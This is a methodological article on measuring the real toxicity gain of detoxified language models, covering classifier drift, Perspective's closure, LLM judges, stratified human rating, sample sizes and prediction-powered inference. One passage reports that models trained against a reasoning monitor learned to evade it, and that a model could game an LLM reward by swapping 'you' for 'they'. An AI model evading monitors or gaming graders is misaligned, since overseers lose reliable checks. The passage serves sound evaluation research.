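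Detoxification papers are especially vulnerable to changes in the scorer because they often copy baseline scores from earlier work. The paper on UDDIA, a method from late 2022, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 and compared it with baseline scores from the 2021 DExperts paper. A few months later, the same UDDIA outputs scored 0.236. When the baselines were rescored too, UDDIA compared less favorably with most of them than it had in the published figures, and domain-adaptive pretraining looked better.

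Researchers introduce a further error when they score new continuations but keep the 2020 division into toxic and non-toxic prompts, because the toxic group then includes many mild prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' toxicity scores rose, particularly on toxic prompts, since only the harsher ones still counted as toxic.

The remedy is to score every text in a comparison on the same date with the same version of the classifier. For a benchmark that grows over time, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed control set of texts whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, all the old results need rescoring, which is possible only if researchers publish their models' texts as well as the scores.

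### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore anything with it. Jigsaw was due to stop handling requests for access and larger quotas in February, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

The closure makes false gains more likely. A researcher who scores a new model with a different classifier and compares the result with published Perspective scores repeats the mistake that Pozzobon and colleagues described, but with a larger difference between the two instruments. In the UniDetox results, the unmodified LLaMA2-7B had a toxicity probability of 0.58 by Detoxify and 0.42 by Perspective. Switching from Detoxify to Perspective would look like a 28% reduction in toxicity with no change to the model.

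Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Anyone can score the same snippets with a new classifier and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but no texts, so users must fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. It also has no scores for a new model's output. A substitute classifier trained on the archived scores could provide them, but it would also learn Perspective's mistakes, so it would be a poor check on any model whose training used Perspective.

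Hartmann and colleagues find problems with each of the alternatives to Perspective. Detoxify is open, so a researcher can keep a fixed copy. But it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and covers only seven languages, where Perspective covered 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Hosted moderation services, like Perspective, run models that the provider can change. OpenAI's is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but users can call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model they are using may change.

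Guard models such as Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open language models that classify text according to a written policy. The policy can include context that Perspective ignored. Two teams using the same guard model with different policies may be measuring different things, so a score is hard to interpret unless the team publishes its exact policy. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. Until one does, they recommend human labels where possible, or an open classifier with calibrated scores.

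### Language models as trainer and judge

General-purpose language models will probably take over much of Perspective's work, and they make it harder to keep the scorer out of training. A single model can write the training examples, give the reward and judge the result. Even when a developer uses it only as a judge, the model under test may have learned from text written by the judge or a related model. Researchers call the resulting bias preference leakage. In detoxification, a judge might rate one response as less toxic than another because it shares the judge's careful phrasing, even though a reader would find the two about equally rude.

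Using a judge from another company protects against this kind of favouritism only if the training text didn't come from that company's models, and it doesn't rule out shared errors. Studies of correlated judges disagree about how much changing providers helps. On toxicity, Yue and Vance report that all seven language models in the comparison, from six developers, had the bias against "you". When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd had called toxic, it was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with four or more uses of "you" or its forms as a harmless comment with none.

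Yue and Vance tested two of those models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, on 1,500 clearly harmless replies from deep in comment threads. When they replaced "you" with "they" by a fixed rule, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%, and Sonnet's from 33.6% to 21.9%. This suggests that a model trained with Haiku as the reward could learn to make the same substitution. Sonnet's scores would then appear to confirm the gain, with about a third fewer flags on text that was already harmless.

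Older, purpose-built classifiers would have been a better check on this error. When Yue and Vance added "you" to harmless comments, Haiku's flag rate rose by about half, while the flag rates of 14 classifier settings changed by −0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations between people and a chatbot, so the bias may matter less for chatbots than for comments, and each kind of text needs its own placebo test.

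The same problem is less obvious with guard models. A developer could use Llama Guard with one policy as the reward and with another as the metric, and call the second a separate evaluation. But the weights and training labels would be the same, so if the model misses an insult under the first policy, it would probably miss it under the second too.

Developers can also keep part of a model's output from the grader. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, from automated graders in reinforcement learning. Wehner and Fritz cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to evade it. If the grader never reads the reasoning, a monitor that reads it remains a held-out instrument. The grader still reads the answers, so the developer needs a different instrument to score those.

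## How to have people rate a detoxified model

Measuring the true gain requires human ratings of outputs from both the original and the detoxified model. In the simplest design, both models get the same prompts, and raters judge one random output per prompt from each model, shuffled so that they don't know which model wrote which. The true gain is the difference between the two models in the share of outputs that raters call toxic.

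A random sample contains few texts with high classifier scores, especially after detoxification. Welbl and colleagues wanted to compare people's ratings with Perspective's scores over the whole range of scores, so they sampled texts by score and corrected for this sampling afterwards.

### Sampling by score

Their scheme has five steps.

1. Generate many continuations per prompt and score each one, together with its prompt, with Perspective. Sort them into four bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 or more.
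2. For each version of the model, draw 300 texts: 35% from each of the two lower bands and 15% from each of the two upper bands.
3. Shuffle the texts from all versions and show each one to at least three raters. Raters see the prompt but judge only what the continuation adds. In the instructions, "Poor people don't deserve to live" is the start of a toxic text if the model adds "in nice houses" and of a harmless one if it adds "in squalor".
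4. Count "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, drop "not sure", and average.
5. Weight each band by the share of the model's outputs that fall into it.

The last step works because every output belongs to exactly one band. If $W_b$ is the share of outputs in band $b$ and $p_b$ is the share of that band that people find toxic, the prevalence is $\sum_b W_b\,p_b$. The developer knows $W_b$ almost exactly, since the classifier can score any number of outputs, and estimates $p_b$ from the $n_b$ rated texts:

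$$\hat p=\sum_b W_b\,\hat p_b,\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\sum_b W_b^2\,\frac{\hat p_b(1-\hat p_b)}{n_b}}.$$

The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people rate a random sample of the texts in each band. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, make the same point about estimating the share of toxic comments on social media. Developers can therefore sort outputs with another classifier after Perspective closes, as long as they use the same version for all of a model's texts.

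The counts below are invented and treat each text as having one verdict.

| Score band | Texts rated per model | Original: share of outputs | Original: judged toxic | Detoxified: share of outputs | Detoxified: judged toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 105 | 80% | 5 | 94% | 2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 105 | 10% | 16 | 4% | 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 45 | 6% | 16 | 1.5% | 9 |
| 0.75 or more | 45 | 4% | 32 | 0.5% | 18 |
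| Total | 300 | 100% | 69 | 100% | 37 |

Without weights, toxicity seems to fall from 23% to 12%, a gain of less than twofold. For the detoxified model, the weighted estimate is

$$0.94\cdot\tfrac{2}{105}+0.04\cdot\tfrac{8}{105}+0.015\cdot\tfrac{9}{45}+0.005\cdot\tfrac{18}{45}=2.6\%.$$

The same calculation gives 10.3% for the original model, so the true gain is about 7.7 points, or a fourfold reduction. The standard errors are 1.8 points for the original model and 1.3 for the detoxified one. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 12 points, or from a 1.4-fold to an 11-fold reduction. These ratings clearly show that detoxification helped, but they couldn't settle whether a tenfold reduction measured by a classifier was overstated.

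### Why the lowest band matters most

For the detoxified model, 99% of the estimate's variance comes from the lowest band, which holds 94% of the outputs but only about a third of the rated texts. One more toxic text there would raise the estimate from 2.6% to 3.5%, while one more in the top band would raise it by 0.01 percentage points. The lowest band also contains all the toxic texts that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, so any blind spot in the classifier would show up there.

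Suppose the raters had found nothing toxic among those 105 texts. The formula would then give that band a standard error of zero, which is obviously wrong. A better approach is to find the toxicity rate at which 105 random texts would contain no toxic ones just 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{105}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 2.8\%.$$

If raters find no harmful texts in the sample, the true rate of harmful texts in the band could still be as high as about 2.8%. Getting this upper bound below 1% takes about 300 texts, all rated harmless.

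For the detoxified model, sampling by score gave a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 0.92 for a plain random sample of 300 outputs. Wu and Resnick recommend oversampling rare scores when one class is rare, and name Neyman allocation as a way to do it. Neyman allocation makes $n_b$ proportional to $W_b\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)}$, which here puts 261 of the 300 texts in the lowest band and lowers the standard error to 0.85. That is only slightly better than random sampling, because most of the remaining toxic text has low scores. Taking equal or nearly equal samples from each band is useful for studying the classifier's false alarms, but a developer who mainly wants to measure the true gain should take most of the sample from the lowest band.

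### How many outputs to rate

To tell two toxicity rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

random outputs from each model.

| Rates to tell apart | Rated outputs per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 2.3% | 150 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2.3% and 1% | 1,500 |
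| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

Showing that detoxification helped takes fairly few ratings, but comparing two models that are both mostly harmless takes many. Checking one model against a fixed figure takes fewer than comparing two such models. If the original model's toxicity rate is known to be 10% and a classifier measures a tenfold reduction, rating about 600 outputs is enough to tell the implied 1% from a true rate of 2.3%.

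Published evaluations can be much smaller. *CausalDetox* (2026), which describes a method that intervenes on selected components inside a model, used 60 prompts. Two of the paper's authors rated the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. This is good practice, but with only 60 prompts, even if they had found no toxic output from a method, its true rate of toxic output could have been as high as 4.9%.

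The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, which isn't true if the same people rate many texts. A strict rater raises the toxicity scores of everything they read. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling existing ratings, including those from the survey of 17,280 people behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They simulated one model that matched the human raters and another with 30% of its responses randomly changed, then tested how many ratings were needed to tell the two apart. By several measures, such as accuracy, 500 ratings were enough if they ignored that the same people had rated whole batches of comments. When they kept the batches together, those measures required 2,500. The fivefold increase doesn't carry over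 directly to a detoxification study, but it suggests treating 1,500 as a minimum and using many raters.

More ratings per text are a poor substitute for more texts if the aim is an average. With a budget of $B$ ratings and $K$ ratings per text, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{K\,\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{B},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}$ is the variance between texts and $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ the variance between raters of the same text. It is smallest at $K=1$. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible for the same budget. But it simulated models whose responses are compared with people's, where the spread of opinion on each item can matter. A developer who wants to know the prevalence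 of toxic text could collect one rating for most outputs and three or more for a subset, to measure how well raters agree.

### Single labels and pairwise choices

Liu and colleagues found a ten-point margin for DExperts, but their raters only compared pairs of texts, so the result did not establish the size of the true gain. If raters stated a preference only when exactly one text was toxic, the margin would equal $p_1-p_2$, the gain in percentage points.

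Welbl and colleagues had raters label each text on its own rather than compare pairs, partly because comparisons can emphasise small changes to text that was already harmless. A model that wrote slightly more politely but produced just as many insults could win most comparisons.

Pairwise choices make small improvements easier to detect, because the same person judges both texts and a rater's strictness largely cancels out. They can show which of two models people find less toxic, but estimating the true gain, or comparing it with the gain measured by a classifier, requires a label for each text. A developer can collect both labels and choices by asking raters to label the two texts separately before choosing between them.

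### How much raters disagree

The researchers behind *CausalDetox* report agreement as a percentage, which can look impressive when toxic text is rare. Two raters who each call a random 5% of texts toxic, without reading them, would agree 90.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Alpha was 0.49 for the unmodified model that Welbl and colleagues tested. If 10% of all verdicts were "toxic", two random verdicts would differ 18% of the time, and with an alpha of 0.49, two verdicts on the same text would differ about 9% of the time. Raters would therefore agree on most texts, but when one rater called a text toxic, a second would agree only 54% of the time.

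People also disagree about texts that most of them find harmless. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, all five raters agreed on only 28% of the comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", though the researchers had deliberately chosen divisive comments.

Some disagreement comes from gaps in the instructions. Welbl and colleagues list cases their raters found ambiguous:

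- neutral reports of war or crime
- quotations of toxic text, including quotations that object to it
- sarcasm and satire
- discriminatory political opinions
- rudeness towards a hateful group, such as Nazis
- reclaimed slurs, when the author is unknown or is a language model
- sexually explicit text, such as health education
- text that only half makes sense

One continuation described a man killed by a motorbike. Three raters called it non-toxic, two were unsure and two called it toxic.

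Text that raters may disagree about, such as crime reports, can affect the measured gain, because detoxification may change how often a model writes it. If a strict filter makes a model write less about crime, raters who consider crime reports toxic will find a larger gain than raters who don't. A developer should decide how to treat such text before rating begins, and could label it separately to see how much the gain depends on that decision.

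### Who the raters are and what they are told

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxicity ratings depend on whether the rater belongs to the group being discussed. They used 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. The posts came from a machine-generated dataset, so they are closer to a language model's output than ordinary comments are. Three members of the group in question and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often called a post toxic. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. A study that recruits raters without regard to background may therefore overcount toxic text about some groups and undercount it about others.

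The design of the task also affects people's ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the same labelling task and found that the amount of text they labelled as hate speech or offensive language differed considerably between versions.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports on a stronger intervention. Its 104 participants each rated ten of 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before rating, 60 of them had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic, then saw a first-person summary of it. This group called posts "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the group that went straight to rating. They also agreed with each other less, with an alpha of 0.066 compared with 0.111.

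The study is preliminary and concerns harm, not toxicity as Perspective defines it. Munir and colleagues chose posts on which background should matter most, so they treat the effect as an upper limit. They acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but consider the lower agreement evidence against this. Still, the difference between 9.5% and 17.3% is large enough to hide a substantial gain or be mistaken for one. If one group rates the original model and another rates the detoxified model a year later, with different instructions, part of the change may come from the raters. Shuffling both models' outputs into one task, as Welbl and colleagues did, avoids this.

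### The strain on raters

Welbl and colleagues repeatedly asked raters how the task affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without toxic language. In their most negative answers, 30.2% of raters said the effect was much more negative, and another 32.1% said it was a bit more negative. The raters were contractors paid by the hour, not by the text. They received training that covered well-being and could switch to other tasks or opt out. The researchers also limited texts with a Perspective score above 0.5 to 30% of the total.

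Sampling by score increases the strain on raters. In the worked example, 37 of the 300 texts from the detoxified model were toxic, while a random sample would have contained about eight. For a strongly detoxified model, random sampling is therefore both easier on raters and more precise. It still exposes them to toxic texts, since 1,500 random outputs from a model with a toxicity rate of 10% would include about 150.

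### Whether human labels are too noisy

Raters' labels can be used to correct a classifier even if the raters often disagree about the same text, because the aim is to estimate an average, not to get each label right. If toxicity means the share of people in some population who would call a text toxic, one verdict from a randomly chosen member of that population is an unbiased estimate of it. Disagreement makes a larger sample necessary but doesn't bias the average. A classifier makes the same error on a given text every time, so scoring more outputs makes its average more precise without removing the bias.

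Only some disagreement between raters is random. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) groups the causes into differences between raters, problems with the text, unclear instructions and true randomness. A larger sample doesn't remove bias caused by unrepresentative raters or poor instructions. Using the same raters and instructions for both models helps with the comparison, but the ratings still reflect the views of that group, not necessarily those of the public.

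Careless ratings do more harm when toxicity is rare. Suppose raters mark 1% of harmless texts as toxic by mistake. The original model's rate rises from 10% to 10.9% and the detoxified model's from 2.3% to 3.3%, so a true gain of 4.3-fold looks like 3.3-fold. Careless ratings therefore tend to make the classifier's gain look more exaggerated than it is. Wu and Resnick's raters first had to answer four questions with clear answers. A majority vote of three raters also helps, reducing a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if the mistakes are independent. But a majority vote counts a text as harmless even if a third of people would find it toxic.

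### Correcting classifier scores with a human sample

A developer who has thousands of classifier scores and a few hundred human labels can combine them by prediction-powered inference. People rate a random sample of the model's outputs, and the classifier scores both that sample and a much larger number of unrated outputs. The estimator in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) can be rearranged as

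$$\hat p=\bar y_{\text{rated}}+\lambda\left(\bar g_{\text{unrated}}-\bar g_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average human verdict, $\bar g$ is the classifier's flag rate and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the classifier gets. Suppose people find 2.5% of 1,500 rated outputs toxic. The classifier flags 7.2% of those outputs but only 6.7% of the unrated ones, so the sample probably contains slightly too much toxic text. With $\lambda=0.27$, the estimate drops from 2.5% to 2.4%.

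For any fixed $\lambda$, the result is unbiased even if the classifier is biased, because the two flag rates are equal on average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that intervals based on uncorrected predictions did not contain the true value in any of its applications. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists toxicity ratings and differences between competing models among the method's uses.

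The labour saved depends on the correlation $R$ between human and classifier verdicts. With the best $\lambda$ and plenty of unrated outputs, the estimate's variance is $1-R^2$ times what it would be with human labels alone. On the original model, the invented second classifier with independent errors reduces the variance by 46%, so a developer needs only about half as many human labels. The reduction is only 20% on the filtered model, where the toxicity rate is 2.3% and human labels are most needed, so 1,200 labels are about as good as 1,500. If the second classifier's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the training classifier's, the reduction falls to about 10%. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would more than double the variance on the filtered model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such a study, and warns that treating predicted labels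 as human ones leads to underestimating the required sample size.

People must rate outputs from the detoxified model. In the earlier example of training against a classifier, the flag rate fell from 12.5% to 1.5% while true toxicity fell from 10% to 5%. Ratings of the original model's outputs would show that the classifier overestimates toxicity by 2.5 points. Subtracting that from the new flag rate gives −1%.

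Wu and Resnick describe two other ways to reuse old labels. One assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same, which in this example gives the −4.7% calculated earlier. The other assumes that texts with a given score are as likely to be toxic as before. This second assumption holds for a filter that selects only by score, if all prompts are equally provocative. It fails after training because the toxic share of unflagged text has risen from 2.3% to 4.1%. The estimate is then a believable 3.2% instead of the correct 5%.

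Wu and Resnick had the same difficulty with real data. They collected human labels for about 3,500 comments from August 2021 and used them to estimate weekly toxicity on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube throughout 2022. The choice between the two assumptions affected the estimates far more than sampling error did, and towards the end of the year it changed whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic. They suggest labelling a second sample from the new data to see which assumption holds. A developer who labels a sample of a detoxified model's output can use those labels to estimate its toxicity directly.
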